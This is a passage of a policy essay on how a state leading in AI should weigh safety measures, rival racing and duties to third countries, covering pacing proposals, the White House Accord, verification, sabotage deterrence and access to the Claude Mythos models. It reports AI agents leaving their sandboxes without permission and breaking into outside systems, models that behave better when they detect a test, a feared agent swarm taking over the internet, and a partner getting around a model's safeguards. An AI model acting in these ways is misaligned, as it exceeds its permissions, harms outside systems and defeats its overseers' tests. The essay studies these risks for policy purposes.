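A state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the emergency, and this may be the biggest obstacle. The state's contribution must be substantial, but tribunals disagree about what counts as substantial. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, foreign investors sued over its emergency measures. The CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because the government's own policies had contributed significantly to the crisis, while the LG&E tribunal accepted the plea for measures taken during a period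 of about seventeen months. A government that announced a race for global dominance, discouraged regulation and left its models open to theft would have trouble describing its rival's response as an outside event. China would have the same trouble, given its stated aim of superiority.

A successful defense would excuse the state only until the emergency ended, when the duty would apply in full again. The articles leave open whether the state must compensate those it harmed in the meantime.

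### What a government would have to prove

A rival's racing does not by itself excuse weaker safety, so a government that cites it must justify dropping each safeguard. To skip a two-week test of whether a new model can escape from its sandbox, for example, the United States would need evidence that China would press ahead even if offered a joint delay that both could verify. It would also have to show that two weeks could plausibly decide who wins. That is very hard to show with a lead of several months, so for most tests the excuse would fail on this point.

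Even if the two weeks mattered, the government would have to weigh the added risk of catastrophe against the harm that third countries themselves expect from a Chinese victory. It would have to explain why better security or more staff for the test could not save the same time, and what it had done to avoid this position. It should also name the date or event that will bring the safeguard back, because a country in the lead will always think its lead is too small.

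Much of the evidence that a rival is racing would be secret. A government's assurance that its intelligence is sound would not be enough, since American estimates of the Soviet missile arsenal in the 1950s were wildly wrong. The government could show the evidence to a few third countries, including some non-allies, that have experts able to judge it. Its case for weaker safety would be strongest if those countries saw the evidence and asked it to go ahead.

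## Choosing safety measures while competing

A government that has to justify each safeguard it drops needs to know what burden each one imposes. Among competitors, the most important burden is delay. Guarding a model against thieves takes money and some convenience, but it protects the lead. Six more weeks of testing may shorten the lead by six weeks. A limit on how fast models may improve could eliminate the lead unless the rival accepts it too. A leading state can therefore immediately adopt the safeguards that cause little delay, use part of its lead to allow for the slower ones, and negotiate with its rival over the rest.

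Third countries will ask whether a safeguard protects anyone outside the state that adopted it, and even a strict one may not. If American officials test a new model only for its ability to attack American banks, their tests do little to protect a bank in Nairobi.

| Cost to the lead | Safeguard | What it does, and against which harm | How it fails | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Securing model weights | Keeps criminals and rivals from running a copy that the developer cannot switch off | Spies, bribed staff, or copying through the model's answers | A rival's model suddenly improves, or nothing shows at all |
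| Little | Isolating test environments | Keeps agents under test out of other people's computers | The agent finds a gap, or staff overlook an alarm | Outsiders complain of strange traffic |
| Little | Reporting incidents | Helps other developers prevent the same accident | Companies define "incident" narrowly | Victims or researchers break the news |
| Time | Testing before release | Finds help with hacking or pathogens before criminals can use it | The model behaves better because it detects the test | Users find the ability after release |
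| Time | Outside audit | Finds faults that could lead to accidents or misuse and that the company missed or hid | The company picks a lenient auditor | A safeguard that passed its audit fails in use |
| Time | Staged release | Limits misuse by admitting a few users first | The company widens access whatever those users find | The dates for wider access never move |
| Time | Capability thresholds | Hold back a dangerous model until safeguards are ready, against misuse and loss of control | The company redefines the threshold when it gets there | The rules change shortly before a launch |
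| Depends on the rival | Shared limits | Rule out some uses, such as AI decisions on nuclear weapons, against escalation | One side cheats, or the terms are vague | Abilities appear that permitted work could not have produced |
| Depends on the rival | Verification | Lets each side check that the other keeps such limits | Work moves to hidden sites | Chip deliveries and power use do not match declarations |
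| Depends on the rival | Pacing | Slows the growth of capabilities so that safety research can keep up, against loss of control | Companies slow one stage of research and speed up another | Capabilities keep growing at the old rate |

### Safeguards that protect the lead

Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or research secrets behind it. Citing a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, Parrack adds that the leading companies are not on course to withstand a government's spies and would probably need help.

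A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, by training its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a campaign by Alibaba that had collected 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Anthropic has early evidence that new defences have cut such harvesting by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences hide the model's reasoning, but they work less well for programming because many of the model's actions take place on the customer's own machine, where anyone can record them.

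Securing an American company's model weights protects a Kenyan hospital from criminals who would use a stolen copy to attack it. It doesn't protect the hospital from the company's own accidents or from the misuse of models that Chinese companies publish openly.

Isolating test environments does more for people abroad, because an agent without internet access can't reach foreign computers. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, which also got into a Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. The failures slowed OpenAI down too. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed it by weeks to months. That doesn't prove that more careful work would have been faster overall, but a government should count the delays caused by accidents as well as those caused by safeguards.

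Reporting an incident takes little time but can embarrass the company that does it. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) explains that the company bears the disadvantages of disclosure and may show attackers where it is weak, while everyone else benefits. A legal duty on all companies removes most of that disadvantage. California and New York have such laws, and New York's gives companies about 72 hours to report. But California's covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, which would exclude everything OpenAI's agents are known to have done in 2026. The reports also go to state officials, who have no duty to pass them on to foreign governments.

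### Spending a lead on tests

Suppose the leading state is eight months ahead and wants to keep three months in reserve. That leaves five months, or nearly 22 weeks, for safety measures. Six extra weeks of testing for each of its next three releases would take 18 weeks and leave the state almost four months ahead.

This assumes that work on the next model stops during the extra tests. Companies usually keep training, so the delays overlap. Every release then comes six weeks late, and the public lead shrinks by a total of six weeks instead of 18. The protection is weaker, though, because the company can use its newest model internally during the tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a later release date would not have prevented the break-in.

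The real lead may be smaller or larger than eight months. If it is 4.4 months, the gap between the best American models and the best downloadable ones, keeping the same reserve leaves six weeks, enough for one release. If it is seven months, Epoch AI's average gap between American and Chinese models, 17 weeks remain, just short of enough for three releases. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap because American companies often hold their best models back internally, and the resulting nine months would be enough for four releases.

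Delaying a release for testing shortens the leader's lead by less if the rival copies the leader's models. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation wins back roughly half of that for China, according to an estimate by the think tank IFP that ChinaTalk cites. If American companies hold a model back, Chinese companies have to wait for it too. Suppose each week of delay slows the rival by half a week. The 18 weeks of testing would then shorten the lead by only nine weeks, and the leader could add about 14 extra weeks per release instead of seven. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate by itself without losing its lead. If the new defences against distillation work, the rival will depend less on American releases and each week of delay will shorten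 the lead by closer to a full week, but the lead would also be larger by then.

Theft is much worse. If a spy copies the second model during its extra tests, the rival gets the leader's best model before the public does, and the leader loses most of its lead, including the reserve. The leader will then be tempted to skip the tests on the third model, but the theft caused the loss. The tests contributed only by keeping the model on the company's servers for six more weeks, which gave the spy more time. A 20% chance of such a theft shortens an eight-month lead by 1.6 months on average. Security that halves the chance saves 0.8 months, so it is worth having even if it delays research by three weeks. It would also benefit third countries, since a thief can remove a model's safeguards and need not repeat its tests.

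A company can also regain a lead it has lost. Parrack estimates that a leading American company, with about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, it would recover 18 weeks of its lead in about 20 weeks, if the rival could not copy its work.

The three-month reserve is the most political number in the example. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, so the government should fix the figure in advance. It should also decide beforehand which test results would stop a release, because better tests may tempt companies to release riskier models, a problem known as risk compensation.

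### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

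1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety rules, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. The US government might have to issue antitrust waivers, as Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports.
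3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei does not want to stop training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to deceive anyone and researchers had little to study. He thinks researchers now have plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

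In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous models, even ones that a company uses only internally. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

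These measures differ widely in effect. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use a model to estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day period by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. The estimates are very uncertain, but they show why a government should ask what a delay would slow down.

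Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A company in that position could benefit from a slowdown. The law proposed in November would partly answer this objection by giving the decision to a government agency. But people in other countries, such as a farmer in Senegal, might object that neither the industry nor the agency is accountable to them.

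Others doubt that the plan would work as described. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also fears that a careless company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a speed limit hard to enforce. Waiting periods partly avoid this problem because an evaluator can check when a company began using a model, but someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to count.

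Lifland thinks the plan is too weak. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he argues that the United States should pause now and try very hard to get a deal with China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful to control.

The timing of the third step is another weakness. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, and thinks that widening the American lead over three to five years would create more room to negotiate. But he also fears a catastrophic swarm within a year. If both forecasts are right, the agreement that would protect everyone would come years too late. China also has little reason to welcome a slowdown proposed by people who are trying to keep it behind.

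Embedded evaluators could protect people abroad if their task includes checking for harm in other countries. OpenAI's staff had seen agents go online without permission in May, and an outsider with the right to report it might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The second step is less promising for third countries. Kenya and Senegal, for example, are democracies but have no frontier companies to coordinate, so they would have no part in setting the standards.

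### The White House Accord

The American government chose a lighter approach. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give officials up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes it as centring on cybersecurity and rejecting compulsory licensing. In September advocacy groups were still asking the government to publish the scheme (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

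On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. It also promises to have an internal team, and then an independent auditor, check that the monitoring works, and to send the reports to a committee of its board.

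The Accord set no dates, but the government has since announced some. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and control standards and board reviews have January dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported that the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is also to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

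Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the Accord has no legal force, no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but her question is a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems.

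The companies promise to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The wording does not limit this to American systems, so the promise would help people abroad a good deal if the companies kept it. The reporting is much less useful to outsiders because the auditors report to the company's board. A hospital in Nairobi might never learn that an audit had found the fault that later harmed it. The signatories said it may make sense to turn these steps into law. A law could require auditors to look for harm in other countries and publish what they find.

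### China's safety standards

China has also been preparing standards. Its national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, has a non-binding framework with a separate tier for advanced systems trained with around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a reference point South Korea also uses. The Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI have written rules that require tests for extreme risks before release, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reports of serious incidents, according to GCSP. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

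Testing models before release matters more in China than in the United States because so many Chinese companies publish their weights, which nobody can recall. Testing whether a model can help people make dangerous pathogens protects a country such as Kenya only if it happens before publication and a bad result stops the release. The planned standards will do most for other countries if they bind every company that publishes weights. Standards that mainly kept political content from Chinese users would do nothing for people abroad.

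Compulsory standards would also make it harder for American officials to say that China ignores safety, but only if China let foreigners see some of the test results.

### Talks with the rival and how to check a promise

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before their agreement on nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The channel for AI incidents followed in September, during a Chinese state visit to Washington. Because no other country is part of the channel, it is useful to third countries mainly when it helps the two powers contain an accident quickly.

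The University of Technology Sydney article argues that the United States can cooperate with China on safety without trusting it, sharing models with it or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries and shared software. Cooperation without trust is plausible for emergency contacts and common tests, but less plausible for a slowdown, because the side that cheats might win the race.

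A simple calculation shows how much checking an agreement needs. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating unnoticed, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *d* the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a state would gain half as much from a breach as it would lose if caught, a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If it would gain ten times as much as it would lose, the chance has to exceed 91%. A state gains little by secretly letting its AI help people make biological weapons, so a ban on that needs only modest checks. It might gain almost everything from a secret sprint to superintelligence, so a ban on that needs much stronger checks. Kumari reports that Amodei makes the same distinction, saying that an agreement must either have strong verification or be so limited that a breach would not give the cheater an overwhelming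 military advantage.

The equipment for a large training run is fairly easy to find. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 90 days takes roughly 32,000 H100 chips, if each manages 400 trillion operations a second, and about 45 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors can count chips, and satellites can detect cooling equipment and power lines. But such a run would fill only a small part of today's biggest data centres, and nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. Inspectors would need access to the machines' records to find out, and neither government is likely to give the other that access soon.

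Limits on pretraining, the first stage of training, also cover less than they used to. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimated that pretraining's share of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share used for later training would rise from 5% to 55%. An agreement that counted only pretraining would miss most of the work that makes models more capable.

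Third countries could help with the checking. The Netherlands and Taiwan know where much of the world's chipmaking equipment and many of its chips go, and both sides might accept inspectors from a country outside the race more readily than each other's. This would also let some third countries see directly the risks they face, though most poorer countries would still depend on what the inspectors chose to tell them.

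### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of restraint that does not depend on trust, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state knows this, which should deter them all from trying. They think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because AI projects are easy to damage.

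The sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering with training runs, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical attacks. The proposal is for governments to keep the threat stable by making clear what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of their projects to avoid mistakes.

MAIM is attractive because it needs no treaty and a state that is behind can use it to restrain the leader. If it worked, it would also protect third countries by discouraging the most reckless projects, even if their owners did not care about foreigners.

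However, the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in important ways. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but an AI project has no moment when everyone can see that it has gone too far. A rival therefore has to act early and on uncertain intelligence. Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact, and probably copies of the weights elsewhere. The attack may delay the project by only some months, and the victim may retaliate. Even if the chance of a false alarm leading to a serious attack were only 3% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 26%.

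Sabotage has often spread beyond its target. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, also infected computers in Indonesia and India. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine, and it crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, among many others. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Malware designed to disable AI data centres could easily reach hospitals and banks that use the same software. Physical attacks could hit third countries directly, because American companies are building large data centres abroad, including in Abu Dhabi. An attack on chip supplies would put Taiwan in danger.

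On its own, MAIM exposes third countries to a new danger in exchange for uncertain protection. Governments that intend to rely on it anyway could reduce that danger by promising not to use self-spreading malware and not to strike data centres in countries outside the race. The first promise would rule out some useful weapons. The second would tempt companies to move risky work to those countries, which would therefore have to agree to inspections in return.

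## Consulting other countries and sharing protection with them

Before anything goes wrong, a leading state can consult the countries at risk and share the information and tools they need to protect themselves. A government can test models and guard their weights without telling anyone abroad, but a hospital in Nairobi can't prepare for a danger it hasn't been told about, and a foreign government can't object to plans it has never seen.

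### Giving notice before a release

The International Law Commission's articles on prevention, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, set out a consultation procedure that begins when the state of origin's assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad. Under Article 8, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the assessment and the technical information behind it, and wait up to six months for their reply before it authorises the activity. Under Article 9, any of these countries can demand consultations on preventive measures. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must still take the other countries' interests into account. A country that has received no notice can start the process with a documented request.

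The International Court of Justice treats the core of this procedure as customary law. In a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it held that a state whose assessment confirms a serious cross-border risk must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The six-month wait is probably not part of customary law. The court also found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along the border without an assessment, so a government can't avoid the duty by never assessing the risk.

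The rule that affected countries have no veto goes back at least to the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957. France planned to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees to a power station and return the same amount before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its agreement. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and give reasonable weight to its interests, but did not need its consent.

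A factory on a river has only a few neighbours to notify, but for a frontier model that could harm people in any country, the United States would have to notify the other 192 UN members. One slow reply could delay the release by six months, which is longer than the 4.4-month lead the best American models have over the best downloadable ones.

Most of this delay is avoidable. The government could send a first notice when training starts, with a forecast of the model's abilities, and send the test results later. Under the voluntary American scheme, officials get up to 30 days with a new model before its release, and foreign experts could study the results during the same 30 days. Article 8 starts the waiting period after the full assessment, so other countries would have to agree to this change. They might well agree, since in practice they currently have no right to any notice. An ability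 that nobody had forecast would still need more time.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, though it must provide as much as it can. An American government could apply this exception to nearly everything about a frontier model. It would sometimes have a good reason, because a full report on how a model helps people make a pathogen is itself of some help to them. A list of unrepaired software flaws, sent to 192 governments, would reach several that hack their neighbours. Different recipients therefore need different information:

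| Recipient | What it receives | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Every government | A summary of what the model may be able to do, how harm could reach that country and which safeguards are planned | Details that would help an attacker |
| Experts chosen by other governments | Full test results and supervised use of the model | Weights and training methods |
| Operators of systems that the model could attack | Flaws in their own systems, with time to fix them | Flaws in everyone else's |

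Kenya already belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes founded in 2024, which could help to choose the experts.

A leading state may also keep quiet for selfish reasons. The US National Security Agency knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. Hackers then published the agency's tool, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it. Someone outside the intelligence services should therefore decide what a government may withhold from other countries.

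### What the United States shared about nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress worried about how few Americans guarded the bombs on allied aircraft. His administration also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks publicly at a conference in Michigan. The Americans disclosed the locks' purpose and general principle but kept the detailed designs and codes secret.

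Rendall and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI. They expect that if one state finds out how to make AI reliably do what its developers intend and shares the method, others will probably adopt it. That is plausible, since no government wants an AI it can't control. Third countries would benefit each time another state adopted the method.

Sharing a general principle is not always enough. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons after 2001 but had not provided the locks, mainly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials also suspected that American devices might contain a hidden off switch. AI safety methods can be similarly hard to share, because some of them also make models more capable. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into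 commercial products. Sandbox designs and tests for dangerous abilities reveal much less, so a leading state could share them first.

Safer weapons are easier to deploy. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept growing after 1962 and peaked at about 7,300 in 1971. NATO's military strategy was the main reason, but the locks weakened an important objection to deploying them. A country with good locks might keep its weapons assembled near the front instead of in pieces in a depot. Similarly, users given a tool for monitoring AI agents could respond by running many more agents, which would offset some of the added safety.

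### Which foreign defenders got Claude Mythos

Early access to AI that finds software flaws can help defenders abroad more directly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for public release. At first only the American and British governments and about 50 mainly American organisations could use it, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. By June the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

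Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* confirms that Canada's cyber centre was among them. Press reports named thirteen of the countries, including Australia, Germany, India and Japan, but none in Africa or Latin America.

Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026) reports that, for most of them, the company estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing users this way is sensible because it protects many people through a few users, but it works against small countries. Even a payment system used by everyone in Kenya would serve only about 55 million people.

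Kenyans still benefit, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, customers everywhere can install the patch. But attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw, so an organisation that installs it late may be in more danger than before. And nobody will patch software written for Kenyan banks unless someone looks for the flaws in it.

Access to the newest models is also easy to withdraw. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5, after a partner found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the ban covered all foreign nationals, even those employed by Anthropic. Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had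 been invited to the programme but learned that it could no longer have access.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with American officials on future releases and tell them about malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Anthropic does not promise in the quoted terms to warn anyone abroad.

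ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed access, but did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Sfrijan's *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (2026). The delay matters because early access helps defenders only until attackers have something similar. If downloadable models are as good at hacking about 4.4 months later, a wait of more than three months uses up most of the defenders' head start.

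Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute usually tests frontier models before their release, lost some of its access. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

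Reports differ on why the US government wanted the models withheld from the UK agency. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official says the government wanted to make American systems secure first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says it wanted to make sure the models themselves were secure. A check on the models could protect everyone. Giving American systems priority is defensible while no attacker has the model, but a public release would give attackers the model before foreign hospitals had been able to prepare.

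The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models for safety tests in October after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country's testing institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain is a close American ally and its institute is unusually well funded, so a country like Senegal could hardly expect the same result from lobbying.

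On 30 November, Anthropic announced access to Mythos 5.2 for verified public-sector defenders in the United States (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A leading state that took its duties to other countries seriously would also set a date for foreign defenders to get access, and promise them notice before withdrawing it. For countries that can't meet the security requirements, the company could examine their software and send them the repairs. Those countries would have to trust an American company with their code, and some would refuse for the same reason Pakistan distrusted American locks for its nuclear weapons.

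### Trading technology for restraint

Sharing can also be part of a bargain in which the recipient gives up something dangerous. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a bargain between a leader and a laggard. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

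In each round of the model, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

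The size of the gap determines whether both sides accept the bargain. In one high-stakes example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its technology. A very large gap also prevents a race if everyday uses of AI are worth less, because the laggard gives up or accepts a deal, but if those uses are worth a great deal, no gap is large enough to prevent one.

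Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing works. Payments let the gap grow until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough that it can still threaten to catch up. It can work even when the leader cannot detect secret research, because a laggard that cheats has to pay for its own research and risks an accident that reveals the cheating. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

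The model has no third country, but one can be added. In the high-stakes example, each state that does research causes the other an expected accident loss of 0.25 per round. A third country that suffers as much from each accident would lose 0.5 per round during a race and 0.25 under the bargain. However, the bargain also guarantees the leader's victory, which a country like Kenya may fear. Kenya would also get none of the technology, because the leader shares it only to get a competitor to stop, and Kenya would not be competing.

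The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered such countries better terms. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Those countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised all members cooperation on civilian nuclear technology. The political scientist Dane Swango doubts that this was a trade, because the United States did not feel bound to help every member and also helped some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise was essential to persuading countries without nuclear weapons to accept the treaty. Either way, the countries that could have built bombs helped win terms that also covered less capable countries.

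*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain for AI modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise get little. They would also use their control over advanced chips to stop outsiders from undercutting these rules. A country like Kenya would not have to threaten anyone to receive a share, but it would depend on rules written mostly by others. China would probably see the plan as another attempt to hold it back, and would have more reason to make its own chips.

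The United States has already used access to chips as leverage without offering other countries much of a bargain. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips and model weights, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Kenya was in the middle group, which faced limits. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. A fairer system would base access on what a country does to prevent misuse, so that a non-ally could qualify by meeting published conditions.

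An international agency could make some of these decisions instead of the leading state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one that would inspect AI projects and spread the benefits. The agency could begin modestly, like the IAEA, whose first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

### When sharing spreads the danger

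In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. According to Stafford and Trager, one of these studies also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes this less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still disagree about whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

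For AI, the danger of sharing depends mainly on whether the recipient could use what it receives to attack someone and whether the giver could take it back. A patch is almost purely defensive once everyone has installed it. Access to a model that finds software flaws can also help attackers, but the company can withdraw it. Model weights are the most dangerous thing to share, because nobody can recall them.

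The number of recipients also matters. Suppose each organisation with access to Mythos has a 0.1% chance per year of letting a criminal use it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case per year is about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. Adding the other 150 would be worthwhile if the harm they prevented each year exceeded roughly 13% of the harm from one case of misuse. That seems likely if the company notices misuse quickly, but much less likely if the new organisations have poor security or seldom fix the flaws they find.

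Sandbox designs are worth sharing even with a rival. If the United States withheld a better design from China, it would gain little in the race and leave everyone exposed to more accidents involving Chinese AI.

### Being heard and being able to block

Every country can take part in discussions of AI at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with at most two from any country, to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel may not prescribe policies, and neither body covers military AI or has the power to stop a release. But the panel could give Kenya evidence that doesn't come from an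 American company, which would help it make a documented request for consultation.

The AI summits have had a similar role. Kenya, the United States and China all signed the declaration of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in 2025. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. None of these summits produced binding rules for developers.

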